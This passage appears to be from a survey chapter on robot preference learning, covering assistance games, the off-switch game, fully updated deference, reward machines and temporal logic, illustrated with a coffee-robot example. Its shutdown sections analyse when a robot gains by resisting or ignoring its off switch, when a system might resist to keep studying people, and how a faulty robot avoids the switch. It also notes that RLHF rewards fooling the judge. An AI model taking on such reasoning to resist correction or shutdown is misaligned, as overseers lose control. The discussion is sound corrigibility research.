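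A person who understands the robot will probably not behave as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. For example, someone teaching the coffee robot might swing the arm much farther from the laptop than necessary to show that it should avoid the laptop. A robot that treated this as the path the person preferred would learn to take unnecessarily wide detours.

RLHF also separates learning the reward from acting on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, argues for combining the two in one policy. A robot with such a policy can limit its questions to those that affect what it does next, and it can plan around answers it expects later. The coffee robot could fill the cup while it waits to hear about the laptop, because it will need a full cup on either route. A combined policy also lets a robot learn from what people do while it works, without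 a separate feedback stage.

Another difference is that RLHF gives more reward to a policy that fools the judge. In an assistance game, fooling people does not by itself increase the reward, because the reward depends on θ and people's reactions are only evidence about θ. But this advantage requires the robot to have a correct model of people. A robot that wrongly assumes people can see the whole desk will still misread their approval.

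*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the cooperative game leaves out important details, because in an efficient solution the person might send the robot all the parameters θ that describe what they want, after which both would run ordinary reinforcement learning. People can't list these parameters, so most of the practical difficulty lies in communicating them, which the mathematics can leave out.

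Solving the game is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see θ. The robot needs to remember only the current situation and its belief about θ, not the entire history. This makes the problem much simpler, but planning over beliefs is still intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. They gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for it, which eventually achieve 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint result. They also proved that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, so a particular task may be much easier.

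### Why a robot would allow people to stop it

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. Their robot has three options. It can carry out an action directly and bypass the person, it can announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or it can switch itself off. Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for being off. The robot's incentive to wait is

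Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The first term is what waiting is worth, and the second is the better of acting immediately and switching off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting for the person's decision blocks the action only when U is negative. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. In that case the robot gains by leaving the off switch alone, because the person's decision shows whether U is negative.

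The coffee robot fits this model if its switch cancels the detour and puts it back on route A, the short route. Relative to route A, the detour is worth 2 points if the laptop matters and −1 if it doesn't. When the robot's probability that the laptop matters is 0.766, acting immediately is worth 1.298 and waiting is worth 1.532. The gain from waiting, Δ, is therefore 0.234, the same as the value of asking. At a probability of 0.99, Δ falls to 0.01.

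People sometimes press the wrong button. If the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, Δ falls to 0.057 at a probability of 0.766 and is −0.189 at 0.99. It changes sign at about 0.82. Above that probability, the robot expects to lose more from the person's mistakes than it gains from their corrections, so by its own estimate it does better if it prevents people from cancelling the detour.

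Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's permission responds to the action's value, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if something random, such as lightning, hit the switch. The first term offsets this loss only if the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions reflect what is good for them.

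The robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler does not know what a fault would look like, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure of itself. The researchers found that as a simulated robot exaggerated its uncertainty more, its incentive to wait rose, but the value it produced eventually fell. The value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. A coffee robot that stopped to check every wrist movement, for example, would be easy to correct but impractical.

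*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that learns a person's utilities from the preferences they communicate. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot must be uncertain about those utilities, or it will disable its off switch. Designers therefore have a reason to avoid models that output only a single best estimate of what a person wants.

### Fully updated deference

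The fall from 0.234 to 0.01 comes from learning alone. As a robot keeps watching people, it becomes more certain of what they want and gains less by letting them correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, made this into a general objection, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an AI system gives equal probability to two conflicting goals and believes that people know which one is right. A compromise scores 0.4 under either goal. If people switch the system off and pursue the right goal themselves, they will score 0.7, so the system prefers to be switched off. But it may also be able to resist the switch, study people until it learns the right goal, and then pursue that goal more skilfully than they could, scoring 1. If studying people lowers that score by less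 than 0.3, the system has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves out this option because its robot can learn about U only from the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a limitation.

Making the system believe that observation can't teach it anything more doesn't close this loophole, as Arbital explains. Deferring to people makes sense only if they act differently depending on which goal is right, and in that case the system can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour carries no information about the goal, the system gains nothing by deferring.

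None of this would be a disaster if the robot's final belief were correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot's sometimes ignoring a shutdown command is useful or a flaw. Smitha Milli and colleagues took the favourable view in 2017, proving that a robot with the right belief about a person's reward can't be expected to do harm by departing from that person's orders. For example, someone who cancels the detour by mistake has reason to be glad if the robot goes around the laptop anyway.

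The right belief has to cover a great deal, because uncertainty makes a system correctable only about the things it is uncertain about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour people like and would take advice on that, but "no paperclips" isn't among the possibilities it considers.

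In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives small examples in which one mistake in the code makes a robot disregard orders. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns from orders, but the faulty formula makes the risky action look better whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases with both the error and θ = 1, the person loses 50 points. Those cases lower the person's average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the person can ever gain from the game.

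Giving this robot an off switch that it may choose to obey doesn't help, because it sees no reason to obey. Carey then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hard-code the robot to shut down when told to | Works: the person can expect 0.9 points |
| The same, but the robot can avoid places where the switch works | Fails: the faulty robot avoids them |
| Also pay the robot a large reward for shutting down | Fails: even the correct robot shuts itself down, so nobody gains anything |
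| Also pay it whatever it expects to lose by shutting down | Works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, fails if it brings a small benefit |

The 0.9 is the expected score when a person orders the safe action and then tells the robot to shut down if it is faulty, which earns 1 point in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small verified module, not on a correct reward function and correct starting probabilities. That is sensible advice for a robot arm, which can't easily avoid a switch that cuts its power, but it is harder to apply to software that can copy itself or act through other programs.

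Supporters of assistance games can correctly reply that a fixed reward with the wrong sign is at least as bad, but a robot that is uncertain about what the person wants still needs an off switch. *Human Control* (2023) gives strict conditions under which a robot playing an assistance game accepts shutdown. Among other things, the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot must know what the person has observed.

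Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) offer a more constructive reply for robots that are confident but should still be correctable. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, they trace some of the difficulty to how robots interpret people's actions. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. To build the first shape, the person must place the next block at the side. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

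Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. A standard robot assigns this move a probability of 1 if the person wants the first shape and 0.5 if they want the second. The probability of the first shape therefore rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so the robot places a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have placed one at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, the person can't prevent the wrong shape, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise the 0.4.

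The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top, which would have ruled out the first shape immediately. A block at the side is therefore a strong sign that the person wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning reaches an optimal solution in games where people can signal each goal with a distinct action. A person can then convey any of the goals, regardless of what the robot believed beforehand.

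They also argue that such a robot responds more readily to people even when its assumption about them is wrong. This needs testing with many kinds of users, because Hadfield-Menell proved in a related setting that pure signalling strategies can perform arbitrarily badly when the robot misreads the person's signal. The remedy also works only for goals on the robot's list. If the person wants a third shape, the new robot will confidently choose one of the two it knows, unless it also detects that neither explains the person's behaviour, which Bobu's confidence estimate is meant to do.

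### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers tested assistance games on tiny problems, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person builds. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, although only a small share are valid at any moment. Both players gain a point when an action brings the building closer to the plan, and lose a point when an action takes it further away.

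The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. An assistant trained with standard PPO built 0% of the house. An extensively tuned version, which counted only the assistant's own actions towards its reward and added a training signal for placing the correct blocks, built 7.2%. PPO had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from one very noisy reward. The reward was noisy because even a sensible guess about where to put a block was often wrong and, in the standard version, the person's actions also affected the reward. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

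AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess, and uses a neural network with four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward is likely to follow from here
- what kind of block belongs in each place
- what the person will do next

A search procedure then tries out sequences of moves. For each candidate action, it samples the person's reply from the network's predictions and scores the result by averaging over the predicted houses. For example, if the network gives a 60% chance that a place should hold stone, putting stone there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, so it is better for the assistant to wait or do something else. Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to predict the moves the search selected,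 the game's outcome, the true house and the person's actions.

The new assistant built 27% of the house when paired with the same simulated person used to train PPO. The researchers then trained it with a more realistic simulated person and compared it with two assistants based on imitation. One predicts the person's next action and performs it, much like code-completion software. The other starts from this predictor and learns from recordings to imitate a human expert acting as the assistant.

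| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated person needed | Helpfulness, rated by real people (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Copies a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 people. Each built the same house alone and with three assistants, in varying order and without being told what the assistants were. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block off the top, it would break off the others.

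Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not include an RLHF baseline. They give two reasons. The first is that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only one acting, and it isn't obvious how to add a second player. The second is that RLHF for language models compares single responses, and the equivalent here would be single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody can say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. However, Christiano and colleagues had already asked people to compare clips of behaviour instead of single actions, which weakens the second reason. Comparing half-minute clips might have worked here too. Without an RLHF baseline, we can't tell from the experiment whether assistance games perform better than RLHF.

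The imitation baseline was also at a disadvantage because its recordings of a human assistant came from only nine building sessions, whereas AssistanceZero practised in simulation with the true plan available to score every move. The gap between 26% and 2.9% is strong evidence that the new method works, but weaker evidence about how well imitation would work with plenty of data.

AssistanceZero's belief is easy to read because anyone could draw the house that its network predicts. When the assistant uses search, it computes its actions from that prediction. However, the researchers found that it did equally well, at 27.3%, when they turned search off and let the network pick actions directly. In that mode the network still predicts a house, but changing the prediction would not affect what the assistant builds. This faster version therefore loses its explicit preference representation with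 no visible change in behaviour.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

AssistanceZero needed a simulated person to train with, and the choice of that person made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models with recordings of real players:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting real actions (lower is better) | Share of a house built alone in 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
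| Noisily rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Copied from recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copied from recordings, with planning added | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model, which most methods in this field assume, predicted people's behaviour least accurately and built much faster than people do. Assistants trained with it or a similar reward-maximising model were the least effective when paired with other human models. The researchers chose the third model for their main experiments. It came from only 18 sessions with five people, which is encouraging.

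Better prediction doesn't settle what people want, however. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and many such combinations lead to exactly the same behaviour.

At least three explanations fit the person's choices in the coffee example. In the first, the person is noisily rational with β = 1 and has weights of −1 for time and −3 for laptops, so they choose route B with probability 0.881. In the second, the person likes wasting time and likes having coffee carried over laptops, with weights of +1 and +3, but tends to choose the worse option, which amounts to β = −1. Route A is then worth 3 and route B 1, so the probability of B is exp(−1) / (exp(−3) + exp(−1)), which is again 0.881. In the third, the person has no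 preferences and takes route B 88.1% of the time out of habit. Watching more trips never changes the relative probabilities of these three explanations. A robot that accepted the second would choose to carry coffee over laptops.

In AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan raised this problem with Shah, who had tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour. Shah agreed that the task is impossible without additional assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough, because the absurd combinations of reward and planner are about as simple as the sensible one. Negating both the reward and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs.

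The practical reply is to make better assumptions, such as those in resource-rational models from cognitive science, which treat people as making good use of limited time, attention and memory. These models exclude someone who reliably picks the worse option, because nobody would spend effort on doing badly. A robot can also check their predictions. If the person prefers route B, they should choose it more consistently when they have time to think and can see the laptop clearly. Someone who chooses it 88% of the time when unhurried and 60% of the time in a rush probably prefers it, and the rushed trips over the laptop were probably mistakes. A fixed habit would produce the same percentage in both conditions.

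This reply supplies the extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires, so it doesn't refute them. The assumption could be wrong for a particular person. *Zero-shot assistance in sequential decision problems* sensibly adds biases to the belief. Its assistant starts out knowing neither what a person wants nor which biases the person has, and it updates its beliefs about both. The designers still have to list the biases to consider, much as they have to list the features a person might care about.

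### Asking about an instruction

People can remove a lot of this ambiguity by talking, provided the robot treats their words as evidence. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which does this. It assumes that the person has planned for both partners and is describing the robot's part. The system computes such a plan for each goal the person might have. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each plan, and a planner estimates how likely their actions would be. The system then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal.

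Suppose the person says "Careful!" as the coffee robot sets off, and that they would say this 60% of the time if the laptop matters and 10% of the time if only time does. The robot's belief that the laptop matters rises from 0.766 to 0.4596 / (0.4596 + 0.0234) = 0.952, although the person never mentioned a laptop. Asking about it would now be worth at most 0.048 points to the robot. A robot that handles language without such a belief has to guess what "Careful!" refers to. CLIPS worked on small simulated problems with short lists of goals, for which a planner can compute every plan.

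When a person's words and actions leave too much doubt about what they want, the robot should ask. KnowNo, developed by researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind in 2023, was an influential early method for deciding when to ask. A language model lists a few possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every step whose probability is above a threshold. If one step is left, it acts, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose. The researchers set the threshold using examples with known answers, so that the kept steps would include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. A statistical method called conformal prediction guarantees this rate for new instructions, as long as they resemble the examples.

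The guarantee was an advance, because language models often assign high probability to wrong answers. But the threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. If the threshold is 20% and the model assigns 70% to going around the laptop and 25% to going over it, the robot asks. It would also ask if those were the probabilities of picking up each of two identical mugs.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) returns to the calculations used in assistance games. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under each guess, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs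 the penalty for asking.

REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that people may correct the robot afterwards. Suppose a question or a correction each lowers the score by 0.1 points, and a correction always comes before any harm is done. If the robot gives route B a probability of 0.766, asking first is worth −0.766 − 0.1 = −0.866. Setting off on route B and accepting a correction is worth −0.766 − 0.234 × 0.1 = −0.789, so it is better not to ask, because the person has to speak only when the robot is wrong. Asking first is better when the action can't be undone, such as pouring coffee into the wrong container.

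REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated household tasks that users want done in particular ways. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points, so asking more isn't always safer. General-purpose reasoning models did worse than REVOIR, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

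Another approach trains the assistant to ask good questions instead of calculating the value of each one. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), software removes details from a complete request, and a simulated user answers questions until its patience runs out. The assistant's reward is the share of the missing details that its final response satisfies. Because the user's patience varies between requests, the assistant has to learn to ask its most useful questions first. Like ADAPT, this training uses a language model to play the user. Unlike these simulated users, people using a coffee robot may not know what they want or answer the question they were asked.

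## Preferences written as logic and as rankings

Ana and Ben share a coffee robot. When one of them hands it an empty cup, it should fill the cup and return it to that person. A reward that depends only on the present scene can't express this, because the scene at the coffee machine is the same whoever handed over the cup. If giving the cup to Ana earns more points, the robot gets it wrong when Ben asked, and if giving it to Ben earns more, the robot gets it wrong when Ana asked.

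### What one number per step can't express

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

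One of their counterexamples needs only two situations and two actions. Suppose a robot alternates between two tables whatever it does, and its owner wants it to use a different hand at each table but doesn't mind which. A policy's value V is the points for its choice at one table plus the points for its choice at the other, so

V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. No choice of points can achieve that.

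Abel and colleagues also wrote an efficient algorithm that, given a full description of the environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen tasks, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Random tasks aren't much like the tasks people give robots, so this is weak evidence of how often the problem comes up in practice. They also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which is more worrying for a robot that moves from one home to another.

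The usual reply is to let the reward depend on more information. In Silver, Singh and colleagues' *Reward is enough* (2021), the agent chooses each action based on its whole history, and the environment that issues the reward can depend on that history too. The environment can then reward the agent for returning the cup to Ana only if Ana handed it over. (The title refers to a different claim, that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence.) In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues cite later work by Abel's group that resolves the two-action counterexample with a simple enlargement of the state.

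For the cup, the enlargement adds one fact, the name of the person who handed it over. The policy needs this fact as well as the reward. Without it, the policy's input would be the same whoever handed over the cup, and the robot would always go to the same person.

I think this reply is right but incomplete, because somebody still has to work out which facts to store. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observe in *Rewarding Behaviors* that finding a good way to do this generally takes considerable cleverness, especially if the enlarged state has to stay small. They therefore let people write the preference in a temporal logic and have software work out what to store.

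### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- ○p: p is true at the next step
- ◇p: p is true now or at some later step
- □p: p is true now and at every later step
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then

"Never carry coffee over the laptop" becomes □¬over_laptop, where ¬ means "not". "Don't deliver the cup before filling it" can be written as ¬deliver U fill.

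Bacchus and colleagues use a version that refers to the past, because a robot should earn rewards for what has already happened. Its operator S, for "since", lets us write the rule for Ana's cup as

give_to_Ana ∧ (¬from_Ben S from_Ana)

The formula for Ana is true when the robot gives her the cup and Ben hasn't handed one over since Ana last did. A matching formula covers Ben. Each formula has a numerical reward, which the robot earns whenever the formula is true. Several formulas can also be used together to make the reward depend on how quickly the robot responds. If delivery within one, two and three steps of a request earns r₁, r₂ and r₃ respectively, a delivery after one step earns all three and a delivery after three steps earns only r₃.

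### A small machine for the cup

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put the same information into a chart of stages. A *reward machine* starts in one stage, moves to another when certain events happen, and issues rewards along the way. Here is one for the cup:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | Ana hands over a cup | Ana's cup | 0 |
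| Waiting | Ben hands over a cup | Ben's cup | 0 |
| Ana's cup | Robot gives the full cup to Ana | Done | 1 |
| Ana's cup | Robot gives the full cup to Ben | Failed | 0 |
| Ben's cup | Robot gives the full cup to Ben | Done | 1 |
| Ben's cup | Robot gives the full cup to Ana | Failed | 0 |
| Any of these | Robot carries coffee over the laptop | Failed | 0 |

Separate software, the *labelling function*, turns what the robot senses into events such as "Ana hands over a cup". The machine passes all three tests of explicitness, at least if the labelling function works. Anyone can read the table, and changing a row changes what earns a reward.

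To plan with the machine, software pairs every situation in the environment with every stage. If the robot and cup can be in 100 situations, the three unfinished stages give 300 pairs. The reward depends only on the current pair, so any standard planning or learning algorithm can work on these pairs. A planner looks for a path from "Waiting" to "Done", and a learner trains a policy that receives the situation and the stage.

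A learner can also benefit from knowing the table. Suppose that during training the robot takes Ana's cup to Ben by mistake. An ordinary learner would find out only that this was a bad idea. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also calculates what the same movement would have earned in every other stage. In "Ben's cup" it would have earned 1 point, so the robot also learns how to serve Ben. With tabular Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the method still converges to the best policy. Another of their methods, which learns a separate skill for each move between stages, may learn a worse one. For example, its coffee-fetching skill goes to the nearest coffee machine even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

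A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it can't count without limit. It can express "make at most three trips" but not "return as many cups as people have given you, however many that is". A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trip, so on its own it can't rank three trips that all satisfy it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one ranking of policies that temporal logic and reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't, and another that Markov rewards can express but temporal logic can't.

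People don't have to write these charts by hand. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) aims to use pairwise comparisons, the same kind of answers that train a reward model, to learn an automaton that ranks behaviours. The formulas the person cares about aren't given in advance, so the system has to infer them too.

### Strict priorities

People often state preferences as an order of importance, such as "never over electronics; among the remaining routes, the fastest". The coffee robot first discards route A, which crosses the laptop, and then takes the fastest remaining route, so nobody has to specify how much extra travel time is acceptable to avoid the laptop.

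When outcomes are uncertain, a scalar reward can't reproduce this rule. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions a preference must meet for a scalar reward to express it, including *continuity*, which this rule violates. Suppose a fast safe trip is worth 0, a slow safe trip −1 and a ruined laptop −1,000. A fast trip with a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruining the laptop is then worth −0.5, so the robot prefers it to the slow trip. As with detours, a larger penalty only moves the threshold, so no scalar reward can represent the preferences of someone who refuses the gamble however small the risk.

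Taken literally, though, that refusal produces silly behaviour. Every route carries some risk to electronics. Suppose route B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident and takes twenty seconds, while a tour of the whole office has a 0.9 in 1,000 chance and takes ten minutes. Under the strict rule, the robot takes the tour. Speed, the second priority, affects the choice only when two routes are exactly tied on risk, which almost never happens with real estimates.

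An obvious repair is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make the preferences run in a circle. Say the robot ignores differences of up to 1 in 1,000:

| Route | Accidents per 1,000 trips | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window side | 1.0 | 3 minutes |
| Middle | 1.6 | 2 minutes |
| Door side | 2.2 | 1 minute |

The middle route beats the window side because their risks count as tied and the middle route is faster. The door side beats the middle route for the same reason. But the window side beats the door side because the difference between their risks is too large to ignore.

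A fixed limit avoids the circle. If anything up to 2 accidents per 1,000 trips is acceptable, the robot takes the middle route. It still needs instructions for days when every route exceeds the limit. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) builds such fallbacks into the logic with an operator called ordered disjunction. With it, Ana could ask the robot to put the cup in her hand or, failing that, on her desk. The language uses fuzzy logic, in which a preference can be satisfied to a degree, and its planner maximises the expected degree of satisfaction. This makes the priorities less strict but brings back trade-offs between them.

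### When two routes have no ranking

Now suppose a cat is asleep beside route B. A longer route, D, avoids both the cat and the laptop. Ana would like her coffee soon and the cat left alone, but she has never said which matters more.

*Conditional preference networks*, which Craig Boutilier and others developed in the late 1990s, suit people who have stated only this much. Each feature gets a small table of preferences, which can depend on other features and apply when everything else is equal. Ana's might read:

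- A shorter route is better than a longer one.
- If the cup is full, keeping away from the cat is better than passing close to it. If the cup is empty, it makes no difference.

The network ranks one route above another only if a series of single changes can turn the second route into the first, where no change makes the route worse and at least one makes it better. With an empty cup, changing D to pass the cat makes it no worse and shortening it makes it better, so B ranks above D. With a full cup, no such series connects B and D in either direction, so they remain unranked.

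Finding the ideal combination of features is quick if the conditions don't depend on each other in a circle. In this example, the ideal is a short route far from the cat, but the desk has no such route. Comparing two routes that fall short of the ideal is much harder in general, because the chain between them can be extremely long.

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, handle unranked outcomes when chance is involved. Suppose the best outcome for Ana is hot coffee with the cat still asleep, and the worst is no coffee at all. Hot coffee with the cat awake and cold coffee with the cat asleep lie in between, with no ranking between them. Under one of the orderings that the researchers study, the planner compares policies on three probabilities:

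| Plan | Hot coffee and cat asleep | Hot coffee | Coffee arrives and cat asleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route B, carefully | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Route B, in a hurry | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Route D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

These numbers are made up, but they show what a partial ranking can do. It rules out hurrying, which is worse in every column, and it keeps careful B and D because each is better than the other at something. If a rule has already excluded the laptop, the different representations give these results for a full cup:

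| Representation | Preference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | Lose 1 point per unit of extra time and 3 for passing the cat | D, with −2 points against −4 |
| Priority order | Electronics first, then speed | B |
| Conditional preference network | Shorter is better, and farther from the cat is better | B and D, unranked |
| Partial order over outcomes | Hot coffee with the cat awake and cold coffee with the cat asleep are unranked | B and D, unranked |

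The first two always produce an answer, but here their answers are opposite, and Ana never supplied the information needed to choose between them. A single reward number can't leave the question open, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Bowling and colleagues call the corresponding condition *completeness*. Equal scores can't represent indecision either, because if B and D were tied, making D one second shorter would break the tie, while Ana might still be undecided.

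If the stated preferences leave more than one policy to choose from, the robot can ask Ana, or somebody can choose weights for the columns, as Rahmani and colleagues do in their experiments. Their simulated bee robot has enough battery for 12 time steps to pollinate tulips, daisies and orchids. Rain can stop it working, and it has to hide when a bird comes too close. The gardener most wants the robot to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower, and doesn't rank "only tulips" against "two kinds, but not tulips first". The method therefore still uses weights, but only to choose among policies that the stated preferences haven't already ruled out.

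A robot that replans shouldn't switch freely between unranked options. It could switch from D to B, then from B to a slightly longer version of D, and end up with a worse outcome than if it had kept D. The planner in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) avoids this by looking for chances to reach a strictly better outcome.

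### From a request to a plan

Few people will write formulas such as ¬from_Ben S from_Ana, so recent systems have a language model write them. In 2023, Yongchao Chen and colleagues reported that their translator, NL2TL, turned English instructions into temporal logic with over 95% accuracy after some training on examples from the relevant domain. Up to one request in twenty could still produce a wrong formula.

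Pan and colleagues, whose robot turns a typed preference into a chart of permitted steps, give "pick red cube first" as an example. They write it as

◇(pick_red_cube ∧ ○◇pick_blue_cube)

This formula is true if the robot picks up the red cube at some point and the blue one later, even if it also picked up the blue one before the red. That doesn't matter if the robot picks up each cube only once, but "¬pick_blue_cube U pick_red_cube" would be safer. Translating "until" literally can also cause a problem. If Ana says "keep off the laptop until I close it", the literal translation, ¬over_laptop U laptop_closed, is false unless the laptop gets closed. If Ana forgets to close it, the robot breaks the rule even by going around the laptop.

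Few users would spot these mistakes in the symbols, but they could spot them in example sequences that software generates from what the formula allows. A sequence that starts with the blue cube, for instance, would obviously be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a related check for reward machines, comparing the path each recorded attempt takes through the machine with the attempt's known category.

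A correct formula can still lead to a plan that the robot can't carry out. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a robot has learned to put a can in a bin and now has to put it on a shelf. Gripping the can from above works for the bin, but the hand then doesn't fit under the shelf above. To deal with this, their system, ReStruct, runs stored demonstrations through the new chart, discards those the chart doesn't allow, and uses the movements from the rest as starting points for the controller. Without this step, success at stacking cubes in the preferred way fell from 98.4% to 14.1%.

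They compared ReStruct with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that received the preference in its prompt. These are the shares of simulated attempts that completed the task in the preferred way:

| Task | ReStruct | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking cubes, two preferences | 98.4% and 76.6% | 37.5% and 48.4% |
| Inserting a peg | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| A sequence of pushes, two preferences | 50.0% and 34.4% | 26.6% and 6.2% |

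When a real robot arm had to pass a teapot, π0.5 completed the task in 81.2% of trials but did it in the preferred way in only 18.8%. ReStruct did so in 100%. π0.5 is a fairly weak baseline, since policies often ignore changes to their prompts. A harder test required five skills in a given order and compared ReStruct with a policy fine-tuned on that order. ReStruct completed all five in 76.6% to 93.8% of attempts, depending on the sequence, compared with 51.6% to 87.5% for the fine-tuned policy.

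ReStruct can only recombine behaviour that appears in its demonstrations, so a formula cannot get the robot around the laptop if no demonstration shows a way around it. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that both task success and compliance depend on the formula the model writes, and suggest refining it over several rounds.

### Connecting symbols to sensors

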